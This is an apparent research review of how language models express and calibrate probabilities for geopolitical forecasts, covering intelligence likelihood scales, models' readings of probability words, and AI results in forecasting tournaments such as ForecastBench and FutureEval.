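A second model can catch these errors when it answers correctly, but two models that are both wrong may well choose the same answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B was unanimously wrong. Ding found less encouraging results with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong. That is about twice as often as their general preferences for certain letters would predict. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong and each had just three wrong options.

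### Three quantities from ten forecasts

When a benchmark question has one right answer, scattered answers suggest that the model doesn't know it, but when several answers are reasonable, a good model may be right to scatter its answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty estimates that work well on unambiguous questions perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones.

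Event questions add a further difficulty, because a model's estimates can be consistent across runs and still leave the outcome uncertain. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the probability that a ceasefire will hold until June, and its answers are 55, 60, 60, 62, 65, 58, 60, 57, 63 and 60%. Every answer is above 50%, so the vote share for "yes" is 100%, but the average stated probability is 60%. The standard deviation is about 3 points. The table compares this case with two others.

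| Ten forecasts | Vote share for "yes" | Average | Spread | US term for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 65%, as above | 100% | 60% | 3 points | likely |
| five of 30%, five of 90% | 50% | 60% | 30 points | likely |
| ten of 97% | 100% | 97% | 0 points | almost certain |

Only the average is an estimate of how likely the ceasefire is to hold, so it is the number to translate into a probability word, provided that similar forecasts have come true about that often. The vote share is the same in the first and third cases, so it would lead to the same word for both, even if it were first converted into a frequency, as Steyvers and colleagues do.

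The spread does not support a likelihood word either. It shows how stable the model's reasoning is from run to run. Write each forecast as

$$p_j = p + b + e_j,$$

where $p$ is the true chance of the event, $b$ is an error that all runs share and $e_j$ is an error particular to run $j$. Averaging removes most of $e_j$, which is why it can improve forecasts, but leaves $b$ untouched, and the spread depends only on $e_j$. In the ceasefire example, a standard 95% interval for the average runs from about 58% to 62%. It predicts where the average of many more runs would fall. If all ten runs relied on the same false report of a troop withdrawal, the true chance could be 20%.

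Changing the prompt does not necessarily make the runs more independent. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a language model forecast economic figures while playing many different personas. The middle half of its forecasts usually lay within 0.001 percentage points of each other, about a hundredth of the spread among human forecasters. The model's errors were about as large as the human forecasters' errors.

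### Does spread predict forecast error?

The spread might still help with the separate confidence rating in an intelligence judgment, if forecasts that vary more between runs are less accurate. Dai and colleagues tested this on their event questions by ranking forecasts by their variance across runs and plotting the Brier score. Forecasts with more variance generally had worse scores, although the relationship weakened among the most uncertain forecasts. Models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a poorer guide to accuracy. The most reliable guide was the width of the Beta distribution from their own calibrator, which had learned from the spread of human forecasts.

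This is some evidence for using spread, but there is another possible explanation. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts get worse Brier scores near 50% than near 0 or 100%, and forecasts near 50% also have more room to vary between runs. Spread could therefore predict the Brier score without identifying any forecast that should have been different. A stricter test would compare forecasts with the same average but different spreads.

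Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, ran a related check on asset prices, using 928 quarterly forecasts from a panel of seven AI advisors, all built on Google's Gemini. In the 25% of cases where the advisors disagreed least, their average forecast was off by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 21.1 in the 25% where they disagreed most. Predicting no change in price gave similar errors in the same two groups, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisors disagreed about volatile assets, which are hard to forecast, and past volatility alone was a better guide to the size of the error than their disagreement was.

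Ramdowar works for the company that runs the panel, and the result may not carry over to politics. The advisors mostly predicted small changes, so their errors could not differ much from those of the no-change forecast. Still, a similar comparison is possible for coups or ceasefires. If the ten runs scatter more for fragile states than for stable ones, an analyst should check whether the scatter predicts errors better than a country's recent history does.

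## Probability words and fixed likelihood scales

Averaging repeated forecasts gives a number, but readers of intelligence reports mostly see a word, and they may attach different odds to it than the writer did. Governments introduced likelihood scales to prevent this, and a developer can use the same scales to control how a model words its forecasts. How much the scales help depends on how models and people understand probability words, and on how much information is lost when a word replaces a number.

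### Poets and mathematicians

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later Kent, who had worked on the estimate, told the head of the State Department's planning staff that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent questioned his own colleagues and found that the odds they had meant also varied widely among themselves.

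Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of probability words. They first chose 11 expressions and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence behind most estimates could support. Their second version started from the numbers and had only five steps.

| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
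| probable | 75% | 12 points |
| chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The table has no row for "possible." Kent wanted to reserve that word for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without modifiers, because "serious possibility" suggests odds without stating them. The current UK term "realistic possibility" would break this rule.

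Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that writers needed the shade of meaning conveyed by phrases such as "may well". They could also point out that many readers would ignore the definitions, which Kent admitted with regret. He also saw that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" can make it sound negligible, even though it deserves attention.

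The mathematicians' best argument is that vague words hide disagreements until it is too late. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

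### A trial of percentages

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using numerical probabilities in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to complaints from senior Pentagon officials about phrases such as "it is believed". Two of the agency's directors also thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, so could intelligence analysts.

From January 1976, analysts put percentages into selected reports, along with a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one of its report series. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years.

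Marchio could not definitively explain why the practice ended. The officials who had pushed for percentages left office, and a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for them. Some analysts feared that percentages would look more precise than the evidence allowed. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, blamed poor training in some cases and a failure to track how accurate the judgments were. The failure to track accuracy matters most for calibration. The survey, which only 17% of readers answered, measured whether they liked the percentages and could not show whether the percentages were calibrated.

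By 2015 the same agency was telling its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood, according to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). The paper tests the usual objections to numerical probabilities in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals. Professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour and so encourage rash decisions. But when professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. Numerical probabilities therefore seem to help readers, but the estimates may need correcting before readers see them.

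### How models read probability words

A model and its reader may attach different probabilities to the word "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested this on 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times for the probability, from 0 to 100, that matched each of 11 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with average human readings that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies.

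On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did. They nearly always gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the expected values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Models also disagreed with one another most about this word, and people disagree about it too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people's values for it ranged from 17% to 89%, which supports Kent's decision to give it no odds.

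Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to assign the words higher probabilities than people do. The average bias per word can be calculated from another measurement in the study, the sum of the values for "unlikely" and "likely", which would be 100 if the two words were exact opposites. The bias is the sum for models minus the sum for people, divided by two.

| Pair of words | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average bias per word |
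|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

If a model gives probability words the same meanings when writing as when reading, people will slightly underestimate its probabilities. For example, it might call a coup "unlikely" when it gives it a 25% chance, and a reader might take that to mean 20%. Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the bias was larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and statistically borderline. The human averages come from decades-old studies, and the test used one wording of the question, so biases of this size could change with a new survey or prompt.

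Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it did not remove the bias, and the models agreed less with one another. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, gave "almost certain" 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

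### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model converts consistently between numbers and words. They gave it a number, such as 37, and asked for a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials.

Some error is unavoidable, because there are fewer phrases than numbers. If a model's answers take only $k$ different values, it minimizes its average error by dividing the scale into $k$ equal ranges and answering with the middle of each. The average error is then a quarter of a range, or $25/k$ points. A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

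| Model | Different values returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, although Mistral 7B was the only one with no good evidence of a link between the two numbers.

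If someone translates evenly spread probabilities into the seven bands of the official US scale, and a reader takes the middle of each band, the average error is 4.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 therefore loses about as little precision with its own choice of phrases as a perfectly consistent user of the official scale would. But the same model chooses and interprets the phrases in this test, so a model that always used "likely" for 20% and read it back as 20% would have no error, even though it would mislead human readers.

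Older models differed from people more. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions, and found significant differences on 11 and 12 of them, respectively. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, but its medians for "almost certain" and "about even" matched. For some expressions, the models' estimates also depended on the language of the prompt. The median for "we doubt" differed between English and Chinese by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5, possibly because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". An agency that uses models on foreign-language reports would want to check for such cases.

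Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose words to fit data. In one question, the model saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to say whether the next one was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so "likely" is a reasonable answer. GPT-4 scored better than chance on all four of their consistency measures, but well short of perfect. It often kept the same word when the question changed from improbable outcomes to probable ones.

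### What a word means and how often it comes true

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, seem to contradict the finding that models understand probability words much as people do. They started with human values for 115 expressions, each based on an average of 336 ratings. They then had models answer quiz questions using such expressions, and fitted a value to each expression based on how often answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, the fitted value of "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people.

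Petridis and colleagues asked models what a word means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often answers with that word were correct. A forecaster whose "very likely" events happen a third of the time may understand the phrase but be overconfident. The low value is therefore better evidence of miscalibration than of an unusual understanding of the word.

Even as a measure of calibration, the individual values look unreliable. "Likely" has a fitted value of exactly 0, as if every answer with that word were wrong. Each dataset contributed only 300 training questions, so many expressions must have been rare. To stabilise the values of rare expressions, the method pulls the values of similar expressions together, measuring similarity by shared sequences of three. If these are sequences of three letters, "likely" counts as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

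The fitted table was still better than the human one at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41 with the human table, worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with the fitted table. When only a model's words are available, a table fitted to its record is useful. But that record comes from quiz questions, and answers the model calls "likely" may be correct at a different rate in chemistry than in forecasts about coups.

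A model's beliefs also affect how it interprets other people's probability words. In 2024 Catarina Belem and colleagues gave models statements in which a speaker expressed uncertainty, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. For the same expression, the models gave higher numbers when they believed the statement themselves. Petridis and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, note that people do this too, but much less. Suppose an analyst writes that a ceasefire is "unlikely" to hold, meaning 25%. A model that expects it to hold may record 35% when converting the report into numbers. A fixed table would prevent this, because it gives each word the same range whatever the model believes.

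### Assigning the word by rule

A developer can take the choice of word away from the model altogether. This constrained mapping has four steps.

1. Ask the model for a number, preferably several times, and average the answers. Suppose the average chance that a ceasefire holds until June is 60%.
2. Correct the number using past forecasts. If events that the model put near 60% happened 52% of the time, the corrected probability is 52%.
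3. Have a program look up the band. On the US scale, 52% is a "roughly even chance".
4. Print the word and the range together: "There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that the ceasefire will hold until June."

The probability has to be corrected before it is converted into a word. Otherwise this forecast would have been reported as "likely", and readers could not have worked out from that word that the probability was 60% and should have been 52%.

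The program needs a rule for every number, including those on the boundary between two US bands or in a gap between UK ones. The US bands stop at 1% and 99%, so an event with a 0.3% chance has no official word. The developer should also check the surrounding text, because if the model adds that the ceasefire "may well collapse", the reader has two statements of likelihood to reconcile.

Averaging also makes the word more stable. Suppose probabilities are spread evenly over the US scale and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the ceasefire example of the previous section. Two single runs on the same question would then produce different words about 20% of the time, compared with about 7% for two averages of ten runs each. Some forecasts will always lie near a boundary, where the printed range can make a small difference look larger than it is. Giving the corrected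 number alongside the word avoids this, if the agency's rules allow it.

Letting the model choose the word is simpler, and a strong model might give similar results much of the time. When Petridis and colleagues gave models the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones. But even a consistent model may use too few cautious words. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. If the output contains no number, a developer cannot correct the forecast before it is put into words, and can only check afterwards how often events called "likely" happened. A new version of the model may also use the words differently without anyone noticing.

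### Calibrating the choice of phrase

Sometimes only the words are available, as in existing reports. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this case in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. It treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, because a word like "maybe" covers a range of values and people differ on what that range is. For example, Beta(2, 2), a curve centred on 50%, might represent "maybe". If the scale from 0 to 100% is divided into five equal bins, this curve has about 10% of its weight in the lowest bin, 25% in the second, 30% in the third, 25% in the fourth and 10% in the highest. To estimate calibration error, the method divides each "maybe" among the bins in these proportions.

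To correct the choice of phrase, the method then calculates how much replacing each phrase with every other would change the calibration error. It looks for the set of replacements that lowers the error most without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. A person can follow the resulting advice, such as replacing 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

Wang, Lam and colleagues first applied this to radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of reports to check each X-ray against a later, detailed CT scan. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For edema (excess fluid), the correction produced by the method was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may".

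They then tested three leading models of 2024 on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Each model stated its confidence in its answers as a number or as one of 12 phrases. To score the phrases, they converted each one to the average of its distribution. The last two columns show the Brier scores after Platt scaling of the numbers and after the phrase replacements.

| Model and questions | ECE, numbers | ECE, phrases | Brier, corrected numbers | Brier, corrected phrases |
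|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Before correction, the phrases were better calibrated than the numbers in every case. This resembles the finding that professionals become more overconfident when they have to give numbers. Part of the reason may be that a phrase such as "highly likely" converts to a less extreme value than the numbers overconfident models tend to state. After correction, the advantage disappears, and the numbers have the lower Brier score in four of the six rows, although the models' accuracy also differed slightly between the two formats. A developer who can get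 a number from a model and correct it using past outcomes therefore gains little by starting from words.

The method has two drawbacks for intelligence work. First, models were better calibrated with phrase meanings proposed by GPT-4o than with meanings from a survey of people, but an agency has to use the meanings in its official scale. Second, the method could advise changing 30% of the uses of "likely" without specifying which ones. Wang, Lam and colleagues chose settings that mostly avoid such splits, because a split could result in different words for two identical judgments.

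### What coarse words cost

"Likely" covers both 56% and 79%, so a reader who sees only the word loses information. Suppose the true probability is $d$ away from the middle of the band, and the reader assumes the middle. The expected Brier score is then worse by $d^2$. If true values are spread evenly over a band of width $w$, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

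The value is $0.25^2/12$, or about 0.005, for a 25-point band such as "likely", and about 0.002 for the 15-point band "very likely". The next table gives the average over the whole range for each of Friedman and colleagues' four ways of expressing uncertainty.

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Number of bands | Average cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs such as "we assess" | 2 | 0.021 |
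| Low, moderate or high confidence, read as likelihood | 3 | 0.009 |
| US scale of 2015 | 7 | 0.003 |
| Whole percentages | 101 | below 0.0001 |

Claude Opus beat a constant base-rate forecast by about 0.023 in the Polymarket backtest by Li and colleagues. Using the seven-band scale would worsen the score by about a seventh of that margin.

This calculation assumes that the differences within a band are real. Suppose a model gives one group of events 60% and another 75%. If the events happen 60% and 75% of the time, replacing both numbers with 67.5% loses information. If they happen 65% and 70% of the time, the model has exaggerated the difference, and 67.5% is closer to the truth in both cases. More generally, let $b$ be the share of the stated difference that shows up in the outcomes. If the middle of the band is right on average, rounding changes the Brier score by

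$$(2b-1)\,\frac{w^2}{12},$$

so it does harm only when $b$ is above one half. The poets' complaint about bogus precision amounts to a claim that $b$ is small in world politics.

Friedman and colleagues tested that claim on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The questions came from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community and covered subjects such as elections, growth rates and nuclear tests. Making the forecasts coarser consistently reduced their accuracy, even with bands like those on the scales analysts now use. The result did not depend on a few extreme forecasts, questions with short deadlines or the scoring rule, and it was not confined to the most educated or numerate forecasters.

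Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs an early-warning project on mass atrocities, that coarse scales discard information especially from the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events. That benefit looks small in Brier scores. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%, and reading 1% as 3% worsens the score by only 0.0004 on average. But a government preparing for coups in 100 countries would expect one coup at 1% and three at 3%.

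These were human forecasts, and the second digit of a model's forecast might contain more or less information. The same test would work on a model's resolved forecasts. If rounding improves the model's Brier score, the developer should correct its probabilities before anyone publishes them to the nearest percentage point.

### How people use the official scales

A fixed scale standardises what the writer means, but readers still have to know the scale and use it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that many don't. They first studied sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as above 90%. Although readers had the official table available while they read, their best estimates fell inside the official ranges only 27% of the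 time in Britain and 25% in Australia. Most people take "very likely" to start much lower, at around 65% or 75%.

To build a scale for intelligence analysis, Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. They drew a curve of the ratings for each phrase and set the boundary between two phrases where their curves cross. They then compared this scale, and the official scales of the time, with how 27 British analysts interpreted the phrases.

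| Scale | British analysts' readings inside its ranges |
|---|---|
| US official | 53% |
| UK official | 56% |
| Based on the Canadian analysts' curves | 79% |

The scale based on the Canadian curves beat the US scale most clearly at the extremes and the UK scale most clearly in the middle. The British analysts' curves for "remote chance" peaked at 17% on average, compared with a US range of 1% to 5%. Their curves for "almost certainly" peaked at 89% on average, compared with a US range of 95% to 99%. This is worrying for warnings about rare events. If a model gave an invasion a well-calibrated probability of 3%, it would print "remote", and some readers would think the risk was several times as high.

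A scale based on how people already use the words would reduce these misunderstandings, but it would be less precise, because people use the extreme words loosely. It would also have to vary between readers. The sample of analysts was small, and the UK has since revised its scale, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. Ho and colleagues recommend printing numbers next to the words, as the last step of the constrained mapping does. The reader then doesn't have to remember the table, and the writer can give a narrower range when the evidence supports it, such as "very likely (90–95%)".

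Putting a number beside the word also reduces how much the subject affects readers' interpretation of it. People read "possible" as more probable when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both are equally common, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review. They also read the same word as a higher probability for frequent events than for rare ones. A reader might therefore assign "unlikely" a different probability for a cabinet reshuffle than for a nuclear test, but "unlikely (20–45%)" leaves less room for this.

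### What carries over to geopolitics

Unlike the other methods for improving probability statements, a fixed rule that turns 70% into "likely" has no parameters fitted to trivia or mathematics, so it applies unchanged to elections and wars. It also stays the same when a developer replaces the model, although the developer must refit the correction applied before it.

The mapping standardises what the words mean but does not correct a wrong number. If a model gives 70% to events that happen 40% of the time, a reader who correctly understands "likely (55–80%)" will still overestimate the chance of the event. Calibration can improve only through the correction in the second step, which depends on having enough past forecasts of similar events.

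Open-ended questions usually provide no such record. If a model gives a 70% probability to the judgment that Beijing will keep seeking the conditions for unification, a program will still convert it to "probably", and the official word may make an untested number look better founded than it is. Kent reserved "possible" for cases like this, where an event is important but nobody can estimate its odds. A developer could add the same exception by having the program print "possible", without a range, whenever the model has no record on comparable questions.

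## How well current systems forecast world events in tournaments and on resolved questions

A probability word is only as reliable as the numerical forecast behind it, so any calibration method starts from how well models already forecast. In 2026 the best forecasting systems built on language models roughly matched skilled human forecasters in several competitions. The tests that measure calibration separately mostly cover older models without those systems' tools, and few of their questions are about geopolitics.

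### ForecastBench

On ForecastBench, AI systems assign probabilities to events that have not happened yet, so, as the research group Epoch AI notes, they cannot have seen the outcomes in training. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the "dataset" questions from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict. The systems' forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

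ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score and weights the two kinds of question equally. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a "Brier Index", on which always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the conversion does not change the ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports tests of whether AI systems were as accurate as superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so chance would often produce a gap as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters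 on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They usually discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

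A more important objection for calibration is that systems can see the market price on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies the price is as well calibrated as the market. That works well for a question on Polymarket, but there is usually no price to copy when an analyst asks about a foreign government's intentions.

### The Metaculus Cup and FutureEval

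People and bots (automated forecasting systems) compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In September, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had since won a seasonal Cup for the first time.

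Entrants collect points over a season of only about fifty questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), so luck can easily decide who comes first among many good entrants. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens such placings to exhibition results.

FutureEval, also run by Metaculus, is a more controlled comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same questions, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. The organisers pick the ten best bots using separate questions that the professionals do not answer, so that a lucky run on the shared questions cannot earn a bot its place. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{pros}}$ are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened, the score is

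$$100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}.$$

This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the professionals did better. The next table lists the results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. To show how large the differences are, the last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

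| Season | Bot team | Average score | Equivalent to 70% from the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | top ten | –11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | top ten | –8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | top ten | –17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | top ten | –20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | top ten | –1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | top ten | –0.26 | 69.8% |
| Summer 2026 | all 274 | –12.08 | 62% |

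The summer gap of 0.26 points per question has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the data provide almost no evidence that either side was better. They don't prove the two sides were equal either, because the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points in each direction, or 66% to 74% in the last column. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to attribute to chance.

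Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The median forecast of all 274 bots did about as badly against the professionals as the top ten had in 2024. This is a warning about agreement methods, because a median gives weak bots as many votes as strong ones. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) found that in the spring season, teams of two to ten bots all did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

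### Calibration on resolved questions

All these scores combine calibration with discrimination, so a system could reach parity and still be somewhat overconfident. Three other tests allow a closer look at calibration, though newer models have since replaced all those tested.

The largest evaluation is Prophet Arena. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a title. All the models received the same news summaries and the latest market prices.

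Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions covering October and November 2025. The models received only each question and the rules for settling it. The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, from September 2026, gave models only the question.

| Test | Model | Brier score | Comparison score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.187 (market price) | 0.042 |
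| Prophet Arena | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.187 (market price) | 0.041 |
| Prophet Arena | Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.187 (market price) | 0.060 |
| KalshiBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.240 (base rate) | 0.120 |
| KalshiBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.240 (base rate) | 0.284 |
| KalshiBench | GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 0.240 (base rate) | 0.395 |
| Polymarket study | Claude Opus | 0.193 | 0.216 (base rate) | – |

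Li and colleagues do not report ECE, but the square root of Claude Opus's calibration error of 0.012 is 0.11, so its forecasts typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points, close to the 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench. The better models in Prophet Arena, which had news and prices, were off by only about 4 points, compared with 6.9 for the market prices. The three tests also used different questions and models, so the gap between 4 and 11 points cannot be attributed to news and prices alone.

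Some of Opus's 12-point calibration error on KalshiBench is noise. With 300 questions spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely match the observed frequency in every bin. If Opus's probabilities had been exactly right, its ECE would still have averaged about 0.06, or 6 points.

The KalshiBench figures for the other models are much less trustworthy, because GPT-5.2 was apparently not the only model that gave its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of the event. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times but gave only 42 numbers below 50.

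On KalshiBench, events that GPT-5.2 seemed to put at 96% happened only 34% of the time. FutureEval provides an independent check on the model. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, nearly all with the same prompt but with different models, and the bot that used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the third-best average score. Forecasts like those on KalshiBench would score about 140 points per question worse than always saying 50%, so a bot that often made them would be very unlikely to have come third.

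Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots in which the two bots differed only in how much the model reasoned. The bot that reasoned more scored better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, it averaged 11.3 points and the other bot averaged 4.6, on a scale where zero is the average entrant's score. Overall scores cannot prove that calibration improved, but they are hard to reconcile with Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes it worse.

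Prophet Arena also shows that the comparison with the market depends on timing. Some models beat the market price when they forecast well in advance, but the market became more accurate than they were as the outcome approached, because traders absorbed late news faster. Warning systems need accurate early forecasts, but three quarters of these events were sports, so the models' early advantage may not extend to geopolitics.

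### Results for geopolitics and politics

About 7% of the Prophet Arena events (roughly 96) were political. Yang and colleagues report that their main patterns held when they reweighted the sample towards a more even mix of subjects, but this is only indirect evidence about political forecasts.

In Nel's results, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than the best constant forecast on both world and election questions. On the six questions under "World", three of which resolved "yes", Opus had a Brier score of 0.262, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.250. On 24 election questions, Opus scored 0.172, much better than its overall 0.227. But only five of those events happened, so always saying 21% would have scored 0.165. The model looked better on elections because their base rate was further from 50%, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. Nel also included 55 questions on other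 politics but gives no Brier score for them.

Li and colleagues had more questions. Their Brier scores on events that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards were as follows.

| Model | Geopolitics, 34 questions | Politics, 64 questions | All, about 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (fewer questions) | 0.138 | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.143 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
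| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.149 | 0.220 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.192 |

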